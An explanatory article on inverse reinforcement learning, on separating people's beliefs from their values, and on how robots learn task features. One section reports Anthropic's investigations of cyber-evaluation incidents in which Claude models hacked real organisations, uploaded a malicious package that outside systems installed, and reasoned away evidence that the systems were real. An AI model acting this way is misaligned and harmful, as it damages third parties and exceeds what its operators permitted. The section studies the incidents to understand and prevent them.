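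The latest work also models how a person's planning varies from moment to moment. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, studied 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. Their program learns one reward function and several policies that plan different distances ahead, and another component sets the mix of policies for each situation. On new episodes, the program predicted 64.7% of the pedestrians' actions and 71.8% of the drivers', compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for a standard method that assumes people look ahead indefinitely.

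This improves predictions of what people do, but it doesn't show that the program is right about what they want. The reward it learned was consistent with the one the standard method learned, so most of the gain presumably came from modeling planning better. The measured foresight is also hard to interpret. A pedestrian who steps out in front of a distant car may not have planned far enough ahead, or she may have done so without noticing the car.

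### How economists separate tastes from beliefs

Economists have studied the same problem since the 1980s under the name *dynamic discrete choice*. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare their methods with those of machine learning and start with a simple count. Suppose a problem has |S| states and |A| actions. A complete record of choices gives the learner |S|(|A| − 1) independent numbers. By Rawat and Rust's count, the rewards, beliefs and discount factor behind those choices contain

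1 + |S|(|A| − 1) + |S|²|A|

numbers. The street corner has three states and two actions, so the learner would have to work out 22 numbers from 3. Most of the unknowns are beliefs.

The usual solution is to assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. The naive observer at the curb makes this assumption about the bike lane. Some newer IRL methods learn directly from recorded moves and never estimate the transition dynamics. Rawat and Rust point out that these methods still assume rational expectations implicitly, because they treat what happened next as what the person expected.

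The assumption does not always cause trouble. Rawat and Rust cite two studies in which researchers fitted a model to one group of people and accurately predicted how another group would respond in a field experiment. These studies are good evidence for the settings they covered, but people there might be much better informed than Alice is about doors.

If the rewards are known, the learner can infer the beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis by Anderson and colleagues, who assumed that a server cares only about winning the game. The researchers could then use where players aimed their serves to estimate what the players believed about their chances. They attributed the players' poor choices to distorted beliefs. Attention-aware inverse planning also used known rewards, in this case to infer what the drivers overlooked.

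Another approach is to watch the same person in more than one environment. According to Rawat and Rust, Cao and colleagues proved that two environments can be enough to identify the person's rewards, up to a constant, if their transition dynamics differ enough. But the learner needs to know what dynamics the person assumes when planning in each environment, so watching Alice in a second closed city would not help.

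Rawat and Rust say there is relatively little work on whether people settle for poor choices because they can't find better ones or because their beliefs are wrong. In Alice's case, the question is whether she can't plan the route or doesn't know about the door.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

A few simple tests would be enough to distinguish between the explanations for Alice's trip. The table shows where she would go, or what she would say, under each explanation, assuming she is honest and acts on what she is told.

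| Test | Prefers fast food | Overlooks the building | Plans only a few turnings ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell her the building is unlocked | Fast food | Bakery | Fast food |
| Start her trip close to the unlocked door | Fast food | Fast food | Bakery |
| Give her the complete route to the bakery | Fast food | Bakery | Bakery |
| Ask which coffee she likes better | Fast food | Bakery | Bakery |

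The first test changes what she knows but leaves the planning to her, while the second makes the planning easier without giving her new information. Each of the three explanations implies a different pattern of results across the two tests, so running both can distinguish them, whereas watching her make the original trip a hundred times would not.

Each kind of test has its own weakness. Telling Alice about the door may also suggest that someone wants her to use it, and she may go to the bakery to be polite. Moving her starting point could draw her attention to the door. Asking her whether she knew the building was unlocked tells her that it was, so the question is useful only once. Asking first which ways to the bakery she had considered is safer, but she may not remember, or she may invent a sensible reason afterwards.

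A real person may both overlook a door and plan badly. Telling her about the door would then not change what she does unless someone also gave her the route, and an observer who only told her about the door would wrongly conclude that she likes fast food.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies to these tests. A complete policy already includes what Alice would do if told about the door, and every reward function is still compatible with it. The tests work only if we assume that she understands what people tell her and uses it to get what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann make a similar point about the poker player. In practice we could learn whether she wants money or Bob by watching her play when she knows his cards, but we would be relying on many normative assumptions. Still, assuming that people use information sensibly is a much weaker assumption than assuming they already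 have it.

### Is a construal just one more bias?

One might object that this distinction is unnecessary. Someone who overlooks a door has a false belief about what would happen if they pushed it, and false beliefs are one of the ways people fall short of perfect rationality. A good model of human irrationality would include such beliefs, along with impatience and overconfidence, so concept mismatch would not be a separate problem.

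This is mathematically right about Alice, since we can always include her construal in her planner, as Armstrong and Mindermann do. The line between the two errors is not always clear in psychology either. For example, Chan and colleagues simulated biases that included optimism and an illusion of control, both of which distort what a person expects to happen.

But a construal is much harder to estimate than the word "parameter" suggests. Impatience may be a single number that a learner can measure in one situation and use in the next, whereas Alice's construal covers every door in a city. Knowing which doors she overlooks in one city reveals little about which she will overlook in another. Overlooking things can also be rational, since a good planner leaves out whatever isn't worth the effort. A learner that treated every omission as a defect would underestimate how sensibly people act on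 what they have noticed.

The objection fails completely when the learner is the one missing a concept. In Bobu and colleagues' coffee example, the robot lacks a feature, but the person guiding it has no false beliefs and her plan is good. A parameter for her irrationality would still improve the robot's predictions, because the robot could treat her detour around the laptop as clumsiness. But it would also make the robot's idea of what she wants less accurate. Similarly, a cook who sorts food by what must be eaten tonight has no mistaken beliefs about meat, dairy and vegetables for a learner to correct.

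So the distinction matters least when a person misses something the learner represents, though it still determines what kind of evidence to look for. It matters more when the learner's own representation is too poor, because no model of human error can make up for that.

### How far did Claude believe it was in a simulation?

In the summer of 2026, the AI company Anthropic had to distinguish between these explanations for the behavior of its own Claude models. It had given them hacking exercises in which a model breaks into a fictional company's machine to find secret text. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access, and some broke into real organizations' systems.

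Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) attributed most of this to the models' false belief that real systems were part of a simulation. Anthropic therefore considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September, it revised this judgment in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which also covered a fourth incident. Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

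The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation. The researchers tested this explanation in several ways:

- **Recognition:** They showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the incident by itself. The copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly acknowledged signs of the real internet in about 1% of its steps.
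- **Changing the evidence:** They returned the model to the point just before it committed to the upload and added signs that the internet was real. The share of runs in which it said so rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went on to act outside the exercise about as often as before, in roughly 45% of runs. A single line stating outright that the system was live on the public internet did stop the upload by the original route. In 22% of those runs, the model then looked for a simulated way to do it.
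- **Asking:** The model admitted possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when the researchers described the answer as a private note. If it admitted some risk and they asked why it was continuing, it usually withdrew the admission.
- **Reminding:** A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped the model 90% of the time if it came immediately before the next step, but only 40% of the time if it came three steps earlier.

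Anthropic concluded that the model was reckless in pursuing the task and that its reasoning was biased, so that it interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue. The model carried on after saying that the internet might be real, so a false belief alone doesn't explain its behavior. Nor does indifference to real harm alone, because an unambiguous statement stopped the upload. The effect of the reminders suggests that the model also tended to keep going simply because it had started.

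The behavior of another model, Claude Opus 4.7, needed a different explanation. It attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, and its reasoning acknowledged that the company was real. Further proof of this barely changed the rate of action against the company, from 69% to 67%. A banner prohibiting access reduced the rate to 23%, and a direct note from the operator reduced it to zero. The model had recognized that the company was real but wrongly classed it as a target it had permission to attack. An investigator who tested only whether the model knew the company was real might have concluded that it didn't care whom it harmed.

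Biased reasoning is a problem for any method that infers beliefs and goals together. The calculation for Alice treated her preference and her construal as independent, which assumes that liking the bakery made her no more or less likely to notice a door. But Mythos 5 seems to have reached its view of the situation partly because that view suited the task. People do this too. For example, someone in a hurry may be quicker to decide that a lane is empty. Inverse construal can represent this link between preference and construal because it assigns probabilities to pairs of rewards and construals, but the learner would have to know how strong the link is.

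Anthropic could return a model to the same moment many times and change one piece of evidence, which nobody can do with a person. It also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Of the 234 steps in which Mythos 5's reasoning described the environment as simulated, 19% showed internal signs that it was real. Anthropic considered this weak evidence, because the tools' output is sometimes made up. Even with these methods, its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

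## Should shared features be secured first or learned together with the reward?

If the designer of the coffee robot described by Bobu and colleagues left out the distance between the mug and the laptop, no model of human error will add that feature. Either someone has to teach it to the robot before the robot learns what the person values, or the robot has to learn the features and the reward together from her behavior.

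### How a robot misreads a push

Suppose the robot knows two features of a path, its speed and its height above the table. It is carrying a mug toward the laptop, and a woman pushes the arm sideways. Her push also lifts the mug a little, because it's hard to move a robot arm in exactly one direction. A common way to learn from such a correction is to shift each weight toward whatever the push changed:

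new weights = old weights + α × (features of the corrected path − features of the old path)

Here α sets how fast the robot learns. If the push raises the mug from 20 to 24 centimeters and α is 0.1, the weight on height goes up by 0.4. The push also moves the mug farther from the laptop, but the robot has no weight for that distance. It concludes that she likes mugs carried high, and next time it may carry one high over the laptop, where a spill would do the most harm.

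The experiments in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* produced this error on a real robot arm. The robot had a feature for height above the table but none for the angle of the mug. When someone pushed the arm to keep the mug upright, the robot kept changing the weight it gave to height, and its movements began to oscillate.

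### When no available reward fits

The remedy proposed there uses β, the number in the Boltzmann model that sets how reliably a person picks better actions. Most methods fix β in advance. If the robot instead estimates β and gets a low value under every candidate reward, the person's actions look almost random. A likelier explanation may be that she is acting on something the robot doesn't represent.

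For a push, the estimate is

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

where u is the actual push and u\* is the gentlest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount. The number of directions in which she can push is k, and λ is how much she dislikes effort. Suppose the woman pushes with a force of 4 sideways and 3 upward. Only the upward part affects a feature the robot knows, so the difference in the brackets is 25 − 9 = 16. If she had really wanted the mug higher, she might have pushed 3 upward and only 0.5 sideways by accident, for a difference of 0.25. The robot's confidence would then be 64 times as high.

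The robot uses this estimate to calculate the probability that the push was about something it represents, and it updates less when that probability is low. It can also stop and ask what she meant.

In one test of the method, 12 people guided a robot arm carrying a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot considered three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When the researchers asked people to avoid the laptop, ten of the twelve demonstrations led the robot to the right answer with high confidence. When they asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, the robot had no feature for that distance. It rated all its possible answers about equally likely and had little confidence in any.

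From a different starting position, though, some paths that avoided the person's body also happened to avoid the laptop. The robot then concluded with high confidence that these people cared about the laptop. The alarm works only when the known features explain the behavior poorly, so it fails when one of them happens to correlate with the missing feature.

In a separate study, 12 people corrected a robot arm as it moved. When they corrected a feature the robot didn't represent, a robot that estimated its confidence ended up closer to the intended behavior than one that treated every push as reliable. When the robot did represent the feature, the two methods did about equally well. People noticed that the robot that estimated its confidence learned fewer things by accident, but they didn't rate it as better at understanding what they wanted, which seems fair because it had only learned to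 ignore corrections it couldn't represent.

Low confidence can have other causes. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing feature (concept mismatch) from a wrong model of how people choose (rationality misspecification). In one test, the robot had the right feature but people still looked erratic. The feature added up the cup's distance from the table along the whole path, so the ideal movement was to drop the cup to table height at once and then slide it along. People instead lowered it gradually, as they normally would with a cup of coffee.

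Bobu and Peng (2022), in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, also consider a feature that the robot has but learned badly. The robot should then ask for more examples of that feature instead of a new one, but it first has to work out whether a feature is missing or badly learned.

### What counts as an aligned representation

In their 2024 survey of more than 100 papers on robot learning, Bobu and colleagues describe the problem in general terms. A person observes a situation through her eyes and ears (o_H), and a robot observes the same situation through cameras and joint sensors (o_R). The person turns her observations into a representation of what matters for the task, φ_H(o_H), and the robot turns its observations into its own representation, φ_R(o_R). Her reward depends on φ_H, while the reward the robot learns depends on φ_R.

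The survey sets out four conditions for a good φ_R:

- It captures everything that matters to her about the task.
- It leaves out what doesn't matter, because irrelevant details can be correlated with relevant ones by chance.
- The robot can recover her representation from it without taking much of her time or effort.
- People can understand it.

The first three go into a single measure of alignment:

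ψ(φ_R, φ_H) = −min_F Σ ‖Fᵀφ_R(o_R) − φ_H(o_H)‖² − λ dim(φ_R)

The sum runs over all situations, or sequences of them. F is the table of numbers that best converts the robot's features into the person's by multiplying and adding. The last term penalizes each dimension of the robot's representation. A perfect score would be close to zero, and worse scores are more negative.

Suppose the mug can be in three places: one meter to the left of the laptop, directly above it, or one meter to the right. A robot that represents the mug's position records −1, 0 and 1. The woman cares about the mug's distance from the laptop, which is 1, 0 and 1. No single multiplier turns the positions into the distances, and the best choice, zero, leaves an error of 2. If the robot instead represents distance in half-meters, as 2, 0 and 2, multiplying by one half gives her feature exactly. With λ at 0.1, the position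 representation scores −2.1 and the distance representation scores −0.1. Adding the color of the tablecloth to the distance representation would lower its score to −0.2.

The position contains all the information the robot needs, since dropping any minus sign gives the distance. But the measure allows only linear conversions, because the robot would need many examples from the person to learn a complicated one. Raw sensor data can therefore score badly even though it leaves nothing out.

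The fourth condition has no term of its own. Bobu and colleagues argue that it takes little extra work to meet once the others are met, because a robot that can easily convert its features into a person's can show that person examples labeled with its current understanding.

The measure is hard to apply because nobody can look up φ_H. In the simulations, the researchers chose it themselves. Bobu and colleagues say they don't offer a practical way to solve the problem they define. The measure also counts an error in a feature equally whether the woman cares about that feature a great deal or hardly at all. And since φ_H always gives the same output for the same observations, it can't represent a day when she sees the laptop but forgets about it.

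### Learning everything from demonstrations

The joint approach needs no list of features. In *deep inverse reinforcement learning*, a neural network takes in the raw state, such as the positions of the robot's joints and of the objects on the table, and outputs a reward. The robot repeatedly generates paths that do well under its current reward, then adjusts the network to raise the reward of the demonstrated paths and lower the reward of the generated ones. The network has to form its own features as it learns the reward.

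When a network learns features together with the reward, the designer can't forget to include a feature such as distance from a laptop, as long as the laptop's position is in the data. But many different networks can explain the same demonstrations. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of someone who demonstrates keeping a cup away from a laptop. From one demonstration, the robot could equally conclude that she wants the cup upright or that she likes curved paths.

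More demonstrations help only if they separate features that otherwise occur together. If the laptop never moves, even a hundred demonstrations won't show whether the demonstrator is avoiding the laptop or that end of the table.

A flexible network also makes mistakes harder to detect. The confidence method works because a robot with three features can't explain very much. If a network can explain almost any single demonstration, its errors become apparent only across a large and varied set.

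*Multi-task training* tries to make up for scarce data by learning one set of features from many related tasks, then fitting a reward for each new task on top. This works well if the training tasks resemble the later ones. Someone has to make sure they do, and according to the 2024 survey, this means listing tasks instead of listing features. For example, a robot that had only practiced with empty mugs would have had no reason to learn about spilling.

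The survey by Bobu and colleagues reports an encouraging result of this general kind from Tucker and colleagues, who trained a network's features on both human task data and extra prediction exercises chosen by the designer. The resulting features were up to 60% better aligned than raw observations.

Joint inference over construals recovered Alice's preference, but it is less flexible than a deep network because it only selects from representations that someone wrote in advance.

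### Teaching the feature first

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) introduced the *feature trace*, a way to teach a robot a single feature. To teach closeness to the laptop, the woman puts the robot's hand directly above the laptop and moves it away until she is comfortable with the distance. She doesn't have to give any numbers. The robot assumes that the feature's value starts high, never rises, and ends low.

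It then trains a small neural network φ to give each state a value, using the same kind of formula that preference learning uses to compare clips:

P(s has more of the feature than s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

Each state in the trace should have more of the feature than every later state. A trace of 31 states, the average in the 2022 experiments, therefore provides 465 comparisons. A second part of the training pulls the starting points of all traces toward the same value, and does the same for their endpoints.

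Traces also cover situations that good demonstrations avoid. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee properly won't hold the mug over a laptop, but a trace starts with the mug there.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) classifies feature traces as purely supplementary. A trace can teach the robot what being near the laptop means but not whether the woman minds it, so the robot still needs demonstrations or corrections to learn how much weight to give the feature.

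### How well taught features work

In the 2022 experiments, Bobu and colleagues first had an expert teach a real robot arm six features. Four traces were enough for simple ones, such as height above the table and closeness to the laptop. A feature that penalized passing over either of two objects, and to a lesser extent between them, needed more. The researchers had to train each feature on positions alone or orientations alone, because the robot picked up spurious correlations when it had both. So the designer still helped decide what the robot should pay attention to.

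They then gave the robot two features and left out a third that mattered. The features-first robot learned the missing one from traces and set its weight from corrections. A deep IRL robot had the same two features and learned the rest from demonstrations. With one to ten traces or demonstrations, the features-first robot came closer to the true reward. Deep IRL didn't improve steadily with more demonstrations, and its results depended heavily on which ones it got.

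The researchers also recruited 12 people who had never used the method. Because of the pandemic, these participants taught the features by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse. Their features were clearly better than random ones, and they too led to better rewards than deep IRL, even though deep IRL had expert demonstrations from the real arm.

A harder test started with no features. The table shows the most data each method got, with the approximate number of recorded states in brackets.

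| Features in the true reward | Features first | Deep IRL |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10 traces, 1 demonstration (370) | 10 demonstrations (640) |
| Two | 20 traces, 2 demonstrations (750) | 20 demonstrations (1,280) |
| Three | 30 traces, 3 demonstrations (1,120) | 30 demonstrations (1,920) |

When the reward depended only on height above the table, deep IRL eventually learned it well. When the reward depended on two or three features, deep IRL learned roughly where the laptop and the person were but traded them off badly, and the robot that learned features first did better. According to the 2024 survey by Bobu and colleagues, expert-taught features cut the alignment error to about a third of its level with raw observations. This error compares the learned rewards with the true one, so it measures the features only indirectly.

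Combining three of the novices' features, however, gave no reliable improvement over deep IRL. Deep IRL again had the advantage of expert data from the real arm, and several participants said they knew what they wanted to show but couldn't do it with a mouse. Still, the same novices' features had helped when the robot was missing only one. A robot with two good features can tolerate a third that is slightly wrong. If all three are slightly wrong, it has no reliable feature to build on, and later demonstrations can change only the weights.

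All 12 participants had a technical background, and the researchers told them which features to teach. In a real kitchen, someone would first have to realize that the robot lacks a feature for distance from the laptop. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* assumes that a person who has just corrected a robot knows what she was correcting. That assumption is reasonable for distance from a laptop, but less so for comfort, which Bobu and colleagues mention as a feature people might not know how to demonstrate.

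### Asking which movements are alike

Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) try to avoid this problem in *SIRL* by never asking people to name a feature. They show someone three movements and ask which two are most similar. A person who cares about the laptop might pick two that both keep well away from it, even if the movements otherwise look quite different.

The robot trains a network φ that turns each movement into a short list of numbers, and it measures the distance d between two movements by the squared distance between their lists. For movements A and B that the person grouped together, and C that she left out, the training reduces

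max(d(A, B) − d(A, C) + m, 0)

and the same expression with A and B swapped. This pulls A and B together until each is closer to the other than to C by at least the margin m. Once the robot has its features, it can learn different people's rewards from their preferences between pairs of movements.

In the harder of two simulations, each movement of a robot arm was described by 2,037 numbers, and the simulated person cared about four features. The features being tested led to better rewards in new situations than features the robot learned without human help or from answers about what people preferred. With real people, the improvement was statistically significant but much smaller, which Bobu and colleagues think is partly because robot movements are hard to judge on a screen. According to the 2024 survey, these features also align poorly when the robot has too few answers to learn from.

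Some participants also said they struggled to trade off the features against each other. This is a problem for learning features before values. For example, movement A might pass close to the laptop with the mug upright, B might stay far away with the mug upright, and C might stay far away with the mug tilted. A and B share the mug's angle, while B and C share the distance from the laptop. To say which pair is more alike, a participant has to decide whether angle or distance matters more, so her answer already reflects some of her values.

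RAPL (Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning) accepts this mixture. It uses people's preferences between videos to adjust how a robot's vision network represents video. The robot then rewards itself for behavior that resembles the preferred videos in that representation. Comparing videos is easier for people than inspecting the network's features, but their answers give no information about a feature that doesn't differ between the preferred and rejected videos.

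### Robots that ask what a demonstration left out

A robot can have every feature it needs and still misread a demonstration. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee and concentrates on keeping the cup upright. She passes a laptop at various distances, and the robot can't tell whether she doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy with the cup to think about it.

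Merker and colleagues represent this by giving each feature its own level of attention, βᵢ. The probability of a path τ is then

P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ))

where θᵢ is how much she values feature i. Only the product of βᵢ and θᵢ affects what she does. The demonstrations therefore fit equally well if she values the laptop but paid it no attention, or if she paid attention but doesn't value it.

The robot looks for features that vary more between demonstrations than they would if the person demonstrating were controlling them. It then tells her, for example, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for a few more demonstrations. When it learns the reward, it assumes that she attended to the laptop only in the new demonstrations and to the other features only in the old ones.

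In simulation, up to five of these extra demonstrations generally taught the robot more than demonstrations of randomly chosen features did. The researchers then tested the approach with 12 people and a real robot arm, comparing the message with giving no guidance and with showing people what the robot would currently do. They scored the quality of the robot's chosen paths on a scale where 1 is the gap between the best and worst test paths. The message raised the score by 0.021, while the other two conditions lowered it by 0.018 and 0.016.

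The effects are small, and most of the gain came from the assumption about attention. Without it, the demonstrations that followed a message lowered the score by 0.017. When the researchers applied the assumption in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer statistically significant. But they could justify it only after a message, because only then did they know what people were trying to show. So asking may have helped mainly by making clear how the robot should interpret the answer.

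People didn't find the task less demanding with the message. Five preferred the message, five preferred watching the robot's current behavior, and two preferred no guidance. The message always named the right feature, so this study doesn't test how well the robot can find neglected features in real people's demonstrations.

The robot also has to decide which features are worth asking about. In the simulations, Merker and colleagues gave a language model, GPT-5.2, a description of the task and eight possible features, and asked whether a typical person would consider each one necessary. This filtered out distractors such as the distance to an apple or a fork. They drew on earlier work on *language-guided abstraction*, which uses a language model to pick out the parts of a situation relevant to a task.

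Masked IRL, a 2025 method, combines language with demonstrations in a similar way. A language model uses an instruction to infer which parts of the state matter, and the robot learns from the demonstrations a reward that ignores the rest. Giving an instruction is much less work for the person than recording thirty traces.

However, these methods can only choose among features the robot already measures. The filter also relies on a guess that a typical person doesn't mind how close the mug comes to the fork, so the robot will never ask about it, even if its user does mind.

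### Which order to use

Teaching features first makes the most sense when only one or two are missing, people can easily demonstrate them, and the robot will use them again. In the three-feature experiment, this approach needed 30 traces and three demonstrations, while deep IRL needed 30 demonstrations. If the features carried over unchanged, ten such tasks would take 30 traces and 30 demonstrations with features taught first, compared with 300 demonstrations for deep IRL. Multi-task training would narrow this gap by letting deep IRL reuse what it learned, but it would still require demonstrations of many different tasks.

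Joint learning is the better choice when varied demonstrations are easy to collect or the reward is very simple. It may also be the only choice when people can't isolate what they care about. For example, someone who can't explain what makes a car ride comfortable can still give a comfortable ride, and a network might learn the pattern from enough examples of their driving.

The biggest risk of learning the features before the reward is that an early mistake becomes permanent. If the robot learned a poor version of closeness to the laptop, no weight on that feature will produce the right behavior. The robot could keep adjusting its features while it learns the reward, but with few demonstrations it might replace a roughly correct feature with a spurious one. It would be safer to allow these adjustments only once the robot has demonstrations from several layouts.

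The most practical compromise is probably the version of feature traces that begins with a correction. The robot starts with the features it has and learns from people's pushes. If its confidence falls, it asks for traces of whatever it is missing, adds the new feature, and reinterprets the push it couldn't explain. This requires human effort only when there is a sign that the robot needs it. But the robot won't ask if one of its existing features happens to explain the push, as when people protecting their clothes seemed to be protecting the laptop.

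Securing the features first also doesn't account for a person's momentary oversights. If the woman guides the mug over a laptop she hasn't noticed under a newspaper, even a robot that has learned exactly what closeness to the laptop means must still jointly infer what she saw and what she wants.

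## What if the person's values are stated in concepts the learner does not use?

Rane and colleagues start from the claim that what a person values, and is even capable of valuing, depends on the concepts she is using. Their model is narrower than this claim, because its reward function assigns numbers to the true states and actions, and a construal changes only the transition dynamics. Alice can be wrong about which buildings she can walk through, but bakery coffee means the same thing to her and the learner.

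This matters when the thing someone overlooks carries a reward of its own. Take the simulated driver who loses 10 points for hitting a traffic cone. If her construal changes only the dynamics, driving onto the cone's square still costs 10 points in her plan, so she steers around a cone she hasn't noticed. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* avoids this odd result by computing the reward on the construed state too:

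R_C(s, a) = R(s[C], a)

Here s[C] is the true state s with every object removed except those in her construal C. If the cone isn't in C, her plan includes no penalty for hitting it, and she may drive into it.

This still covers only omissions, so the same reward function R applies to both the driver and the learner. If a person uses a concept that the learner lacks or would split into several, her values may not correspond to any reward function over the learner's states.

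### A shopper who wants natural food

Suppose Nina buys food if the packet says "natural". She believes the word marks a single kind of food, which comes more or less straight from a field, contains nothing artificial and is good for her. The learner has no such category. It represents labels, ingredients and effects on health separately, and in a real shop they come apart:

| Food | Packet says "natural" | No synthetic additives | Good for her health |
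|---|---|---|---|
| Porridge oats | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Honey and nut bars, mostly sugar | Yes | Yes | No |
| Plain frozen peas | No | Yes | Yes |
| Wholegrain cereal with synthetic vitamins | No | No | Yes |

Every week Nina buys the oats and the bars and leaves the other two foods. A reward for the "natural" label fits her choices perfectly, but a robot that learned this reward could satisfy it by sticking the label on whatever was cheapest, and she would call that fraud. A reward for health is probably closer to what she wants, but it mispredicts her choice on three of the four foods.

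Perhaps Nina only wants to be healthy and treats the word "natural" as a sign that food is good for her. Her case is then like Alice's, because she has a false belief about what the bars will do to her, and the learner could infer that belief together with her reward. But she may also dislike eating things made in a laboratory, or care about how farmers grow her food. She thinks natural food has all these qualities, so she has never had to choose between them. Any reward the learner assigns to a bar that is free of additives but bad for her therefore implies a trade-off she hasn't considered.

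Guessing wrong can be harmful. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies a learner that treats people's judgments of a situation as measuring how good it is in itself, when those judgments also reflect what the situation will lead to. In the paper's main example, confusing the two even slightly produces severe misalignment. A robot that valued naturalness for its own sake might keep buying Nina the bars while her health got worse. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that inverse reinforcement learning generally has this problem, because it recovers a person's preferences and not the values that produced them.

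The learner can't look up the right boundary either. Deppen (2026) reports in *How to deliver clean labels in the age of ultraprocessed foods* that food companies struggle to meet shoppers' expectations partly because the terms have no clear definitions. Zimmerman (2026) reports in *Ultraprocessed foods definition immediately sparks confusion* that a long-awaited US proposal to define ultraprocessed food contained carve-outs and contradictions that left experts wondering how it would work in practice.

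### The pointers problem

In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth (2020) describes the general difficulty in terms of *latent variables*, which are parts of a model that explain observations but are not directly observed. For example, we infer a tree from the light that reaches our eyes. Wentworth imagines an ideally rational person who chooses whatever maximizes the expected value of u(X), where X is the set of variables in her own model of the world, most of which are latent.

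The person cares about the things themselves, not just her impression of them. For example, she wants other people to be happy, not just to look happy to her, even if she will never meet them. But these things are variables in her model, and they may not correspond to anything outside it. Someone who cares about the happiness of ghosts wants them to actually be happy, whatever she believes about them, even though ghosts don't exist.

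The *pointers problem* is the problem of finding what, if anything, corresponds to the variables a person cares about, either in the world or in another model. Trees are fairly easy to match because examining one tree tells you something about the next, a pattern that even an alien could recognize. The concept of a ghost matches nothing, and Nina's "natural" has several partial matches.

If the learner uses Nina's model of the world, it will make bad predictions, such as that the bars will keep her well, but if it uses its own model, it will lack the concepts that her reward function takes as inputs. Wentworth points out that making the learner more accurate doesn't help, because its designers can improve its model but not hers.

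Asking people to rate outcomes doesn't avoid the problem. Wentworth imagines an AI that asks people to rank pictures of possible worlds. In some worlds, a genocide is taking place in a country that rarely makes the news. People rank the worlds where they happen to see pictures of mass graves low, and don't notice anything wrong with the others. The AI may conclude that they want mass killings kept out of the news.

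### Translating a goal into a new model

The same problem can arise within a single agent. In this literature, an *ontology* is the set of states or things that a model contains. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) uses the term *ontological crisis* for what happens when an agent adopts a better ontology but its goal is defined only in the old one. For example, an agent may want to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms, and then adopt a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects.

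De Blanc's solution is to translate the goal. A map φ gives, for each state in the new model, the probability that it corresponds to each state in the old one. The value of a new state s is then an average over the old states o:

U_new(s) = Σ φ(o | s) U_old(o)

To find φ, de Blanc also looks for a map in the opposite direction and adjusts both until each model can simulate the other as closely as possible. If we translate a new state into the old model, predict there what an action will do, and translate the result back, we should get what the new model predicts directly. The agent should also expect the same observations from a state and its translation. The search minimizes the total disagreement, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

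De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor four squares long and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The table shows the translation, with a different goal added in the last column.

| New square | Old square it corresponds to | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was old square 2 |
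|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect. But this goal is easy to translate because the agent can see the end of the corridor in both models.

The last column is less convincing. If the agent wanted to be one step from the left-hand door, the new middle square should be worth nothing. If it wanted to be near the middle, that square should be worth the most. The value of 0.5 reflects how the squares behave in the two models, not why the agent wanted to stand there. Similarly, a translation might rate Nina's sugary bars as half natural without showing what she liked about natural food.

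The old model also has no good equivalent for the new middle square. Translating that square into the old model and back gives the original square only 28% of the time. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and impractical for large models, and presents it as a way to start the discussion.

*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) applies the idea to machines that learn values from labeled examples. In one example, programmers want a machine to make diamond, so they label its training examples by counting the carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. The machine later develops a nuclear model of physics, which contains protons, neutrons and electrons but does not treat atoms as basic objects. If the machine is 99.9% sure of this model and can't find any carbon in it, it will be indifferent between all the outcomes the model predicts. Its choices will depend entirely on the 0.1%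 chance that basic carbon atoms exist somewhere.

We would want the machine to work out that the programmers meant a nucleus with six protons when they said carbon. Soares calls this *ontology identification*, which means finding what the training labels referred to in the machine's own model of the world, even as that model changes. Perhaps the machine could reinterpret its old examples whenever it found a better model, but Soares thinks this would need new ideas before anyone could use it.

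Even diamond has borderline cases. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* asks whether the machine should count carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. It compares this to the question of how much we should care about chimpanzees, which have some human mental abilities but not others. The facts about neutrons or brains don't settle these questions, because redrawing a category that someone values involves a judgment about what is worth valuing.

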